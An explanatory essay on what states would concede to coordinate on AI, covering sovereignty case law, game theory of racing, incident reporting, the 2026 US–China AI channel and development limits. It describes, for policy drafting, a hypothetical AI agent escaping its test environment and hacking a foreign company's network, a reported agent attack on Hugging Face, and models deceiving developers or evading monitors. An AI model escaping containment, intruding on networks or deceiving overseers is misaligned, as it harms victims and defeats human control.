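# What states would have to concede to coordinate on AI: information sharing, development limits, deployment restrictions and common standards

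## What a state gives up when it makes a binding commitment

International coordination on artificial intelligence (AI) means agreement between governments about how they, and the companies on their territory, develop, test, release and use AI systems. Proposals range from voluntary statements of principle to treaties with inspectors. Most focus on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, because these systems could cause harm across borders, for instance by helping someone carry out a cyberattack or build a biological weapon. *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks* (Stauffacher, 2026), a paper for the Geneva foundation ICT4Peace, cites a 2024 United Nations report which found that 118 countries, most of them in the Global South, were not part of any major international initiative on governing AI.

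Governments now decide for themselves whether to keep a model's abilities secret, how powerful a system to build, who may buy or download it, and which technical rules apply. A binding treaty would attach conditions to some of those decisions and remove others. The sovereignty a state gives up in a commitment is the freedom of decision it loses by accepting it, including the freedom to keep secrets and to make the final decision. Both in law and in past practice, states have been able to give up part of their sovereignty and keep the rest, though politicians often talk as if a country must either keep or surrender all of it.

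### Sovereignty in law and in politics

On 21 March 1921, a British steamship, the *Wimbledon*, arrived at Germany's Kiel Canal with 4,200 tons of munitions and artillery stores for the Polish naval base at Danzig. The canal's traffic director turned the ship away because Germany had declared itself neutral in the war between Poland and Russia. But the Treaty of Versailles, which Germany had signed after the First World War, required it to keep the canal open to the ships of all nations at peace with Germany. Germany argued that the right to remain neutral was so essential to its sovereignty that it could not have signed that right away in advance.

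In *Case of the S.S. "Wimbledon"* (1923), the Permanent Court of International Justice, a forerunner of the International Court of Justice, accepted that a treaty restricts how a state may use its sovereign rights. But it declined to call the restriction an abandonment of sovereignty, because "the right of entering into international engagements is an attribute of State sovereignty". The judges cited the Suez Canal, which its territorial sovereign, the Ottoman Empire, had agreed to keep open in peace and war. Belligerent warships had passed through it many times, and nobody had thought this made the empire less neutral.

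The court also said that judges should read a clause limiting sovereignty narrowly when its meaning is doubtful, but may not read it against its plain terms. Drafters of an AI treaty therefore need to word its limits clearly if they want them to hold in full in a dispute.

Four years later the same court heard a case about a collision at sea. In August 1926 the French mail steamer *Lotus* had struck a Turkish coal ship, killing eight Turkish nationals, and a Turkish court had convicted the French officer of the watch. France argued that Turkey could prosecute only if a rule of international law permitted it, while Turkey argued that it needed no permission where no rule forbade it. The Permanent Court of International Justice sided with Turkey. It reasoned that the rules that bind states come from their own free will, and that "restrictions upon the independence of States cannot therefore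 be presumed". It added that the first limit on that independence is that a state may not exercise its power in any form on the territory of another unless some rule allows it.

Under these two holdings, international law contains no general rule against training an AI model of a given size, so a limit exists only where states have agreed to one. Foreign inspectors also may not enter a data centre without the host state's consent, so a treaty that limits development has to create a right to inspect as a separate concession. Lawyers still argue over how far the freedom in *Lotus* extends, but the rule about territory is much less controversial.

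Neither case settles what sovereignty consists of. The political scientist Stephen Krasner (2001), in *Rethinking the sovereign state model*, separated four meanings of the word:

- Interdependence sovereignty is a state's ability to control what crosses its borders.
- Domestic sovereignty is the authority of a government inside its own country, and its ability to make that authority effective.
- Vattelian sovereignty, after the eighteenth-century jurist Emmerich de Vattel, is the exclusion of outside authority from a state's internal affairs.
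- International legal sovereignty is recognition by other states as a body that can make treaties.

Krasner calls the different kinds of sovereignty "a basket of goods that do not necessarily go together". Somalia in the late 1990s had little control over its borders, yet no outsider ran its institutions. The members of the European Union used their international legal sovereignty to make treaties that set up a court with authority over them, and so gave up some of their Vattelian sovereignty. An AI treaty would do the same, but it may also give a state more control over what crosses its borders. A government can do little to stop its citizens from downloading a dangerous foreign model, but it can bargain with the foreign government over whether the model is released at all.

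Whether a state concedes freely also matters. Krasner distinguishes agreements that rulers enter because they expect to gain from those that stronger states force on weaker ones. He lists Versailles, which Germany signed as a defeated power, among the peace treaties that breached the sovereign state model. The reasoning in *Wimbledon* is sound law, but it upheld a treaty that is a poor model of consent, and it will not reassure governments that suspect an AI treaty of serving the strong. States have in any case never been as sovereign as textbooks suggest, as Krasner argued in an earlier book, *Sovereignty*, since rulers endorse non-intervention but break it when it suits them.

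Legal arguments seldom win the domestic debate over a binding commitment. When President Woodrow Wilson brought home the Covenant of the League of Nations in 1919, Senator Henry Cabot Lodge campaigned to defeat it, and the United States never joined the League. According to Brookings' *The Sovereignty Wars* (2017), the core issue was whether the country would keep its freedom of action and shape its own destiny. Lodge accepted that the United States had the legal power to sign but objected to the terms.

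### Hard law, soft law and four questions

How much a commitment costs depends partly on its legal form. Five scholars of law and politics, Abbott, Keohane and colleagues (2000), in *The Concept of Legalization*, describe that form along three dimensions. Obligation is the degree to which a rule legally binds a state, so that others may judge its conduct under international law. Precision is the degree to which the rule defines without ambiguity what it requires, allows or forbids. Delegation is the degree to which states have given third parties authority to interpret and apply the rules, settle disputes and perhaps make further rules. Hard law is high on all three, or at least on obligation and delegation. Soft law is weaker on one or more. The dimensions vary independently, as the ratings by Abbott and colleagues show:

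| Agreement | Obligation | Precision | Delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| World Trade Organization rules on intellectual property | High | High | High |
| US–Soviet arms control treaties | High | High | Low |
| Vienna Convention on the ozone layer (1985) | High | Low | Low |
| Helsinki Final Act on European security (1975) | Low | High | Low |
| Group of Seven | Low | Low | Low |

The second row is relevant to a possible agreement between Washington and Beijing because it shows that two hostile nuclear powers accepted precise, binding limits on their most important weapons while giving almost no authority to anyone else. Agreements can also become stricter over time. Two years after the loosely worded Vienna Convention on ozone, governments added the Montreal Protocol, which was binding and detailed but still delegated little authority.

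Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal have argued that the middle and lower parts of the range from soft to hard law may best accommodate states whose interests differ, in large part because of sovereignty costs. Abbott and colleagues write that softer forms are common where "norms are contested and concerns for sovereign autonomy are strong", which describes AI well. But what a state gives up depends on a commitment's content as well as its legal form. A non-binding declaration can contain the same demand as a treaty, and some treaties may require very little of their members. A drafter therefore has to ask four questions about the content of any proposed commitment.

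1. What freedom of action does the state lose? A duty to report accidents leaves a government free to build what it likes. A ceiling on the size of models does not.
2. Who gets to see what? A legal obligation already exposes a state's conduct to judgment by others. Inspection goes further and, after *Lotus*, needs express consent. For a military programme the loss of secrecy may hurt more than the limit it is there to police.
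3. Who decides? Someone has to say whether a given system falls under the rule and whether a state has broken it. The answer may be the state itself, the parties jointly, or an outside body whose rulings the state cannot veto.
4. How quickly can the state take the concession back? A government can resume a paused training run within days of leaving a treaty. It cannot recall a secret it has disclosed. Form matters here too: Guzman and Meyer (2010), in *International Soft Law*, observe that soft law makes existing rules easier to renounce.

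A state may accept a stricter term in exchange for a looser one. For example, it may accept a severe limit if it can leave in three months, or a permanent duty if the duty is light and the state judges its own compliance.

### Why a state would concede anything

If every commitment limits a state's freedom, the obvious reason to accept one is that other states accept it too. In the table, two rival states, A and B, each choose whether to restrain their frontier AI development or race. Each cell lists A's payoff first, and higher numbers are better.

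| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B restrains, A gets 3 by restraining and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by restraining and 1 by racing. Racing is therefore A's better choice whatever B does, which game theorists call a dominant strategy, and the same is true for B. Both race and get 1, though both would have preferred the 3 they would get if both restrained. In this situation, known as the prisoner's dilemma, neither government is foolish or malicious, and exchanging promises does not help because each government still does better by breaking its promise.

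A binding commitment helps if it changes the payoffs. If the numbers are treated as amounts and a violator suffers a penalty *c* through retaliation, lost trade or lost reputation, racing against a restrained rival yields 4 − *c* and racing against a racer yields 1 − *c*. Restraint is then the better choice in both cases when *c* is greater than 1. If the other side detects a violation only with probability *p*, the expected penalty is *p* × *c*, so with an even chance of detection *c* has to exceed 2. The legal scholar Andrew Guzman (2003) names three ways to raise the expected penalty for breaking an agreement, which are making it a formal treaty, providing for mandatory dispute resolution, and monitoring. Each also requires a state to give up more sovereignty. A state that wants its rival's promise to be credible has to accept the same measures for its own.

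Repeated interaction can partly deter cheating even without an enforcement mechanism. Suppose the two states face the choice every year, and each holds back until the other races, then races every year after that. A state that cheats gains 1 in the first year (4 instead of 3) and loses 2 in every later year (1 instead of 3). It gains nothing overall by cheating if it values next year at least a third as much as this one. That condition is easy to meet, but it assumes that later years will resemble this one. A government that expects a short lead in AI to settle the contest permanently would not expect cheating to cause it any later losses.

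The game changes if the table's payoff for a joint race is worse than the payoff for restraining alone, say −1 for each side, because two hurried programmes make a catastrophic failure likely. If B races, A now does better to restrain (0) than to race (−1), but if B restrains, A still prefers to race, so racing no longer dominates. This game, known as chicken, has two stable outcomes, and in each of them one state races while the other restrains. The fear of being the only one to restrain, which drives the prisoner's dilemma, no longer gives a state reason to race, but the temptation to exploit the other side's restraint remains. Each government also gains by convincing its rival that it will race regardless. Protecting mutual restraint still takes a penalty greater than 1.

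One might object that a disaster caused by a lone racer would harm the racer as well as other states, so the payoff of 4 in the first table is too high. If that payoff is cut to 2, each state prefers restraint as long as it trusts the other to show restraint too. The two states then mostly need reassurance, and punishment matters little.

Much of the disagreement over AI treaties is therefore about which numbers belong in the table. Stauffacher argues that a promise to avoid outcomes that would endanger every country's development does not meaningfully constrain any country's development. That is persuasive to a government that believes in the danger, but many governments give the danger low priority. *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, a memo from Stanford's Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance that draws on a June 2026 workshop held with the Carnegie Endowment, reports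 that large-scale risks have not been central to the debate in many middle powers and emerging economies, because officials see them as remote or less urgent than economic concerns. The table also leaves out important complications. It has two players, although the world has many, and it treats each state as a single decision-maker, although private companies do most of the building.

### What an agreement would regulate

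Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). For most large language models, it is roughly six operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for each token (a word or piece of a word) of training text. A model with 400 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens therefore needs 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³), or about 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Regulators use training compute as a rough proxy for capability, and the European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk above 10²⁵ FLOP. The proxy becomes less reliable as better algorithms achieve the same capability with less compute. It also excludes the compute a finished model uses while working on a problem.

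AI chips are the specialised processors that perform these operations. A chip that can do 10¹⁵ operations a second, and averages 40% of that in practice, does about 3.5 × 10¹⁹ in a day. The training run above would take 10,000 such chips roughly 104 days. Chips are expensive physical objects that can be counted, and only a few companies can design or manufacture the best ones. This makes chips the easiest part of AI for a government to control, and export controls, national laws that require permission before a technology goes to foreigners, have concentrated on them.

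Model weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who has them can run and modify the model. At two bytes per number, the weights of a 400-billion-parameter model take up 800 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Someone can therefore steal a model in an afternoon, even if it took months and a building full of chips to train. Some developers keep their weights secret and sell access to the model over the internet. Others publish the weights, making the model "open-weight", and nobody can reverse the release because copies spread at once.

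Evaluations are structured tests of what a model can do and how safely it behaves. An evaluator might ask a model to break into a simulated company network, or check whether it refuses to help with a pathogen. Success proves that the model has the ability, but failure is weaker evidence that it doesn't, because a better-designed attempt might have succeeded. The results are also sensitive, because a finding that a model can discover unknown software flaws is both a safety warning to its developer and military intelligence to a rival state.

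Stauffacher writes that only a handful of actors, concentrated in the United States, China and Europe, have all the energy, compute, data, talent and capital that frontier development requires. *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Brookings Institution and the Centre for European Policy Studies, also puts the United States, China and the European Union in the top group, and places India, Japan and the United Kingdom in a second group with strengths in several areas. The United States, home of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, leads in frontier models. China has DeepSeek and other strong developers, several of which publish their models' weights, and Europe's best-known developer is the French company Mistral. A treaty limiting frontier development would therefore directly restrain very few governments, while the rest would be deciding whether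 to support rules for an industry they do not have.

### What governments mean by sovereign AI

Many of those other governments now say they want "sovereign AI". Stauffacher, who proposes binding rules for extreme risks and would leave most other matters to national governments, distinguishes three claims in the phrase.

Infrastructure sovereignty is national or regional control over computing, data centres and cloud services. Its main purpose is resilience, and it is largely compatible with international rules, since a country can own its data centres and still report accidents in them. But commercial data centres have begun to serve military operations, and in June 2026 attackers struck several in the Gulf for that reason. A government that regards its data centres as military assets will be slower to open them to outsiders.

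Capability sovereignty, the ambition to train frontier-class models at home, conflicts with coordination much more directly. It adds competitors to the race in the table above, and a government that has spent heavily to catch up has little reason to accept a limit that would keep it behind the leader. Regulatory sovereignty, the right to set national rules on deployment, data and content, conflicts with common standards because each country can require something different of the same model. This conflict is limited, since countries that disagree about what a chatbot may say about politics can still agree on how to test whether it can help make a weapon.

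Researchers disagree about how far governments will push these claims. Frazier (2025), in *The Dangers of AI Sovereignty*, distinguishes a strong form of sovereignty, in which every input is domestic, from a weak form that leaves some control with trusted allies. He expects countries to drift towards the strong form as they come to see dependence as intolerable. Tanner and colleagues think full independence is infeasible for almost any country, because minerals, energy, chips, data and talent come from too many places, and more recent evidence supports their view. The workshop memo from Stanford's Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance describes countries as wanting something more modest than full independence: room to choose, and protection against a supplier that cuts them off. When the US government blocked access to Anthropic's Fable model in 2026, foreign reaction focused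 much more on Washington's "kill switch" than on what the model could do.

A state with little or no capacity to train frontier models gives up almost no freedom it could use today if it accepts a ceiling on frontier training, though it may resent losing the option. Rules on what it may deploy, and a foreign supplier's power to decide what it may have, restrict it a great deal.

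## Sharing information about capabilities and incidents

A government that agrees to share information gives up only secrecy, and how much depends on what it has to disclose. Reporting that something has gone wrong reveals the least, followed by declaring large training runs and data centres, then handing over evaluation results. Letting foreign or international evaluators use the model themselves reveals the most.

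For any of these, an agreement has to specify five things: what event triggers the duty to share, the deadline, who receives the information, how the recipient may use it, and who else may see it. Governments can announce a channel without specifying nearly any of this, as the United States and China did in September 2026.

### When openness helps an attacker

The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that rivals seldom agree to arm less, although both would save money, because of the monitoring an agreement needs. Monitoring that reveals enough to prove compliance may also reveal enough to help the other side attack. They trace this problem through Iraq's weapons programmes after the 1991 Gulf War, the arms competition between the world wars, and the Cold War. They estimate that these arms races account for almost 40% of the world's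 arming over two centuries. Iraq had destroyed most of its banned weapons but kept obstructing United Nations inspectors, partly because it feared that what they learned would guide an attack. The fear had some basis, since American intelligence used the inspections to eavesdrop on Iraqi security services.

An agreement is possible only if the least a state must reveal to convince its rival is no more than the most it can reveal without giving that rival a military advantage worth using. Negotiators can lower the minimum by accepting weaker proof, or raise the maximum by making the disclosed facts less useful to an attacker.

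Coe and Vaynman wrote about agreements that limit weapons. A duty only to share information sets no limit, so states have less to prove and *a* is smaller. But sharing the information exposes them just as much, and a government that fears attack will weigh that exposure whatever the purpose of the disclosure.

### Notice of serious incidents

The best precedent for an incident clause is the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, which followed the Chernobyl disaster. Reactor 4 exploded early on 26 April 1986, but the Soviet government announced nothing until the evening of 28 April, after workers at a Swedish nuclear power station had detected the fallout. Experts drafted the convention in Vienna in July and August. A special session of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) adopted it on 26 September, and it entered into force on 27 October. The drafters had a head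 start because the IAEA had issued voluntary guidelines on the subject in 1985, but those guidelines had not led the Soviet government to report the accident any sooner.

The convention applies when an accident at a listed type of facility has sent, or may send, radioactive material across a border in a way that could affect another state's safety. The state responsible for the facility must notify the countries at risk and the IAEA "forthwith", but the convention sets no deadline in hours. It must report the accident's nature, its time and, where appropriate, its exact location. It must then promptly supply any available information that would help others limit the harm, such as the assumed cause, the make-up of the release, the weather and monitoring results. Recipients may use this additional information freely unless the sender marks it as confidential. Every party names a contact point,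 and the IAEA keeps one open around the clock.

The list covers "any nuclear reactor wherever located", including those on warships, but omits nuclear weapons. A separate article allows states to report other accidents if they wish, and the five recognised nuclear-weapon states declared that they would report weapons accidents voluntarily. The drafters thus made reporting voluntary for the most sensitive category and binding for nearly everything else. An AI convention could likewise impose a reporting duty that covers commercial developers and make reporting voluntary for classified systems.

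In the autumn of 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected a cloud of radioactive ruthenium, but no state had reported an accident. Scientists later traced the cloud to the southern Urals, where Russia runs the Mayak reprocessing plant, but Russia denied that Mayak was the source. A self-interested government's decision to report an incident depends partly on how likely other states are to find out anyway. Suppose that chance is *q*, reporting does the government harm *d* through embarrassment and exposed detail, and being caught hiding the incident does it harm *m* through lost trust. The expected harm from silence is then *q* × *m*, so the government reports only if that exceeds *d*. With *d* = 1 and *m* = 4, it reports when the chance of discovery is above one in four. For nuclear accidents *q* is high, because fallout drifts into other countries, where detectors can pick it up.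 An AI failure inside one company's network may leave no trace abroad, so a duty to report it would depend almost entirely on good faith. A duty that starts when an AI system reaches someone else's computers is easier to sustain, because the victim may find the evidence first.

### What Washington and Beijing agreed

President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington on 23–25 September 2026 produced one sentence on AI incidents. It appears in the seventh item of *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, and commits the two countries to establish "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents". The same item sets up a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November. The White House's version, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China*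 (2026), differs slightly. It refers to "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI in general, and puts the next exchange "by November 2026". ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduces the White House wording beside the Chinese text.

Neither text defines an incident. A similarly short clause in a 1971 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union did specify which incidents required notification. Each country promised to notify the other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident involving a possible nuclear detonation that could create a risk of nuclear war.

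Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who pushed for the channel in the talks before the summit, has since given some of the missing details. He described an emergency hotline for major dangers such as AI agents that escape control, according to Sing Tao Daily's *中美將於深圳重啟AI安全對話 商討風險管控與應急機制* (2026). The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that in a speech on 10 November he called it a direct channel for the two countries to alert each other to serious incidents.

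Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that nobody had explained which incidents would justify using the channel, or what each side would tell the other. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement on who would answer an alert or what would happen next. Bessent has given no deadline for warnings, saying only that they should be prompt.

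The Chinese side knows about these gaps. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, published by Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, lists what the November talks should settle. The list includes which events a state must report, how quickly, with what information, and what happens if it fails to do so. People close to the Chinese negotiators told the account that the two sides ran short of time in September and left the specifics for November.

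One obstacle is disagreement over who decides whether an incident is serious. Huxiu's commentary *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026) describes this as the main unresolved dispute and says Beijing does not want the definition to become one-sided. It also retells a September CNN report about a near miss that would test any definition. An American military analyst had used a chatbot whose report wrongly concluded that a Chinese cargo ship was carrying nuclear weapons parts to Iran. US forces were preparing to board the ship when a senior analyst caught the mistake. The Pentagon declined to comment, and neither government has linked the episode to the channel. A trigger written for runaway agents would not cover this incident, because no model had escaped and no developer had lost control of anything. The episode may fit better under a separate September promise by the two militaries to conclude a memorandum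 on crisis communication.

The US and Chinese trade teams discussed AI during their consultations before the summit, as China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported on 21 September. China's Commerce Ministry called this the first dialogue, although officials from the two countries had also met on AI in Geneva in May 2024, under President Biden, with no lasting result. The September talks covered sharing information on risks and early warnings of threats, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*, and produced a promise of a dialogue and an incident reporting channel.

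Evidence of the November exchange is harder to find. Bessent had said the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue. The Chinese account of that meeting, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi urged more communication on AI safety risks and on keeping AI under human control, but doesn't mention a session of the dialogue or the opening of the channel. Bessent's summary, in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), concerns human involvement in military decisions. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports an agreement on "minimum guardrails", which neither account confirms. On 24 November, the caption to an opinion piece, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), still described the next session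 as due that month. So the channel has probably still only been promised, and has no operating rules. The two leaders expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

The promise still has some value. Wang Zichen of the Beijing think tank Center for China and Globalization told the Associated Press that the emphasis on working-level contacts and crisis management suggested an effort to make stability last beyond the two leaders' personal diplomacy (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026). But if no event obliges the states to use the channel, neither gives up any freedom or gains a right to information from the other.

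### An agent in a foreign network

Suppose an American developer is testing an AI agent, a model that carries out long tasks on a computer by itself. On 1 March 2027 the agent finds a flaw in its test environment, reaches the internet and breaks into the network of a logistics company in Shenzhen, where it copies some passwords. The attack injures nobody and does little damage. The developer's staff notice it on 3 March. This scenario is plausible, since Huxiu's commentary lists an autonomous agent's attack on the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, among recent incidents.

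California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers of frontier models 15 days from discovery to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. That would make the deadline 18 March. But the law defines such an incident narrowly. It covers stolen or altered weights, or loss of control over a model, only where death or bodily injury results. It covers catastrophic harm, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars of damage. And it covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Unless the agent covered its tracks, the developer could reasonably decide that it owes California no report. (A shorter deadline of 24 hours applies when an incident threatens imminent death or serious injury, which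 this one does not.)

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Large developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of determining that it has occurred, so the deadline here would be 6 March if they made that determination at once. Lawmakers amended the act to bring it close to California's, and the same doubt about coverage probably arises.

| | Does the example trigger it? | Deadline | Who receives the report? |
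|---|---|---|---|
| California | Probably only if the agent deceived its developer | 18 March | State Office of Emergency Services |
| New York | Probably the same | 6 March | State Department of Financial Services |
| US–China channel | Unspecified | None | Unspecified office in Beijing |

Neither state law provides for sending reports to China. California's office may pass reports to the federal government but does not have to, and Washington may or may not then alert Beijing. Meanwhile, the company in Shenzhen finds missing passwords and connections from American addresses. Its investigators could easily conclude that this is an American intelligence operation, which is the kind of misunderstanding Bessent said the dialogue should prevent.

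A better clause would start from the intrusion, whether or not anyone was hurt. Europe has a model for this. Developers that have signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI promise to report serious cybersecurity breaches involving their models within five days. A US–China text might run as follows:

*Each party shall notify the other's contact point within 48 hours of a developer on its territory discovering that an AI system has, without authorisation, entered or damaged computers in the other's territory. The recipient may use the notice to protect people and networks, and may not publish it or base penalties on it.*

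For that to work, each country's law would have to require companies to tell the government within, say, 24 hours. In the example, Beijing would then hear by 5 March. A fuller report could follow two weeks later.

Beijing might not believe this explanation, because a spy agency whose operation had gone wrong could also blame a runaway agent. The notice should therefore include times, network addresses and the technique used, so that the victim can compare them with its own records. These details are weak evidence of intent, but they are enough for the victim to clean up its systems. They reveal little that the victim's logs would not, except that the developer took two days to notice. Coe and Vaynman's problem hardly arises here, because *a* is small and most of the exposure has already happened.

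### Declarations of training runs and data centres

In a declaration, a state tells others that a large training run is planned or under way, or that a data centre able to host one exists. Governments have already demanded this information from companies at home. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations, and owners to report computing clusters capable of 10²⁰ operations a second. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The European Union's AI Act gives a developer two weeks to notify the Commission once a model's training reaches 10²⁵ operations, or once the developer knows it will.

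An international version has to specify whether companies must declare a training run when they plan it, begin it or finish it. The other side can object only if it is notified in advance. The text must also specify whether rival governments receive the declaration directly or a common body holds it for them. It should bar governments from using the declaration for export controls or military targeting, though a ban on targeting is hard to police.

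A rival can use a declared chip count and run length to estimate a model's scale and when it will be ready. Suppose a state declares a site with 100,000 chips and a run of 90 days. If each chip averages 3.5 × 10¹⁹ operations a day, as in the earlier example, the run comes to about 3 × 10²⁶ operations. The rival cannot work out the quality of the data or the algorithms, which may account for much of a developer's lead.

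Satellite photographs show a large data centre and its power lines, but not which of several dozen buildings holds the most important run, or in which months. Coe and Vaynman's argument is strong here because a declaration reveals both, which is a serious matter after the attacks on data centres in the Gulf in 2026.

India and Pakistan partly solved a similar problem. In 1988 they agreed not to attack each other's nuclear installations, and since 1992 they have exchanged lists of these every 1 January, even during several military crises. Neither inspects the other's list. The promise raises *s* a little, because attacking a declared site breaks a specific commitment, but it would not stop a government that had already decided on war. An AI agreement could also reduce the exposure by having states declare only a region and a total amount of computing power, and disclose exact addresses only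 if there is a dispute.

### Evaluation results

In November Bessent proposed that the two countries exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. This would mean sharing methods, which is a much smaller concession than sharing results. American and Chinese experts can agree on how to test whether a model helps a novice make a pathogen without disclosing how any particular model performed. Even methods need restricted circulation, though, because some test questions are themselves dangerous. In his opinion piece in Caixin, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri suggests that the two countries next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. If the two governments agreed on required tests, each would soon want to know how the other's models had scored.

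A clause on sharing test results has to specify which models it covers, how soon after testing the results are due, and whether the recipient gets a summary or the full record. Who receives the information matters more for test results than for incidents, because an AI safety institute can use a result to prepare defences, while an intelligence service will use it to rank targets. A government can always pass documents from one to the other, so negotiators should draft the clause on the assumption that it will.

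What a state exposes by sharing test results depends on the subject. If a test shows that a model gives amateurs serious help with a biological weapon, both countries face the danger and neither gains much of a military edge by learning of it. A finding that a model tends to evade its monitors is embarrassing, but rivals also have an interest in solving that problem. Cyber results are more sensitive because the full record may contain working attacks on software that both countries use, and both governments like to keep some software flaws secret for their own use. The United States has a formal process for deciding which flaws its agencies may keep secret, and China has required companies since 2021 to report flaws in their products to a ministry within two days.

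A single clause covering all "evaluation results" would therefore be a mistake. For biology and loss of control, a state could report whether a model has crossed an agreed danger level, with a short explanation. In cybersecurity, the detail needed to assure other states may well exceed what is safe to share. A summary would not be enough, because a state can understate its model's ability, and a full record would reveal too much. States could realistically commit only to reporting serious flaws to the companies that can fix them.

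### Access to the models themselves

A state that doubts a rival's results can ask to run its own tests. The most limited access lets evaluators question the model as a customer would. Deeper access lets them switch off safeguards or retrain the model, which shows what someone who stole it could do with it. The deepest access lets them inspect the weights.

Granting access to models would be a bigger concession for the United States than for China, at least at present, because several Chinese developers release open-weight models and the leading American developers do not. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation needed nobody's permission to evaluate DeepSeek's models, and published its results in September 2025. Chinese evaluators cannot evaluate an unreleased American model without permission. A nominally reciprocal access clause would therefore give China much more than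 the United States, unless it also covered unreleased Chinese models.

Testing by an evaluator also carries a commercial risk, because a strong model's outputs can be used to train a weaker one, a practice known as distillation. According to Huxiu, three US agencies accused six Chinese companies of distillation on 8 September, shortly before the talks. Capping the number of questions an evaluator can ask reduces the risk. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples when it distilled its R1 model into smaller ones in early 2025, so an evaluator limited to 10,000 questions would collect just over 1% of that number. But researchers in the same period got large gains in reasoning from only 1,000 well-chosen examples, so a cap cannot be the only safeguard.

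The agreement should specify when access begins, how long it lasts, who chooses the evaluators, and what they may take away. Access must begin before release to be useful. The host can run the model on its own machines and keep the outputs on site, with a report that both sides approve. Evaluators from a third country might be acceptable to both. Britain's AI Security Institute already tests American models before release, though under voluntary arrangements with companies from an allied country.

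Coe and Vaynman's argument is strongest here, though its strength depends on the model. A rival that can only put questions to a model already on sale learns little that a paying customer couldn't. Access to an unreleased model shows the rival how capable the most advanced models are. For a model built for military use, *s* is close to zero, and no plausible agreement will include such a model.

### Why governments refuse, and what drafters can offer

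A government that is ahead may not want its rival to know by how much, since the news could prompt a crash programme to catch up. A government that is behind worries that a poor result will invite pressure. Reporting results in broad bands helps both, as does a simultaneous exchange, in which each side deposits its report with a third party and sees the other's only after both have arrived. Delaying disclosure also helps, but a result disclosed six months after release gives little warning, so drafters should resist long delays for any result tied to a danger level.

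Intelligence agencies also object, because reporting an incident would expose the source if the government knew about it only from intercepted messages. The usual solution is to let the state withhold how it learned of the incident. Drafters should not let it withhold the incident itself, or any government could avoid the duty to report by classifying whatever embarrassed it. If a company on the state's own territory has already reported the same incident through ordinary channels, the exception should no longer apply, because the source is safe.

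Trade secrets are easier to protect in an incident notice than in an evaluation, because the recipient needs to know what the system did and how to stop it, but not how the developer built the model. California exempts incident reports from its public records law, and the 1986 convention lets a state supply information in confidence. Still, an American company will doubt that a Chinese ministry would keep its secrets from Chinese competitors, and Chinese companies have the same doubt about the US government. Leaving out technical detail is safer than relying on a confidentiality clause, which is difficult to enforce between rivals.

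Fear of blame may be the hardest obstacle to overcome, because a notice is in effect a written admission that something went wrong. Civil aviation has dealt with this problem since the mid-twentieth century. Under Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the treaty on international aviation, the only purpose of an accident investigation is to prevent further accidents, not to apportion blame or liability. An AI agreement could say that a notice is not an admission of legal responsibility, as long as this does not stop the logistics company in Shenzhen from claiming compensation on other evidence.

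## Limiting the development of dangerous systems

Unlike duties to share information, limits on development restrict what a government may build, and it must accept them before anyone knows what the forbidden systems would have been worth. An agreement could use five kinds of limit. A cap on training compute forbids large training runs, and a cap on chip clusters forbids assembling the hardware for such runs outside supervised sites. A capability threshold forbids models that can do certain dangerous things, however little compute was used to train them. A waiting period stops a developer from immediately using a new model to develop its successor. A research ban forbids the search for better training methods.

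*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), the strictest detailed draft, combines the two caps with a research ban. It proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to halt progress towards superintelligence, defined as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit whose leaders argue that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would lead to human extinction, and the draft's terms make sense only in light of that belief.

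### A ceiling on training compute

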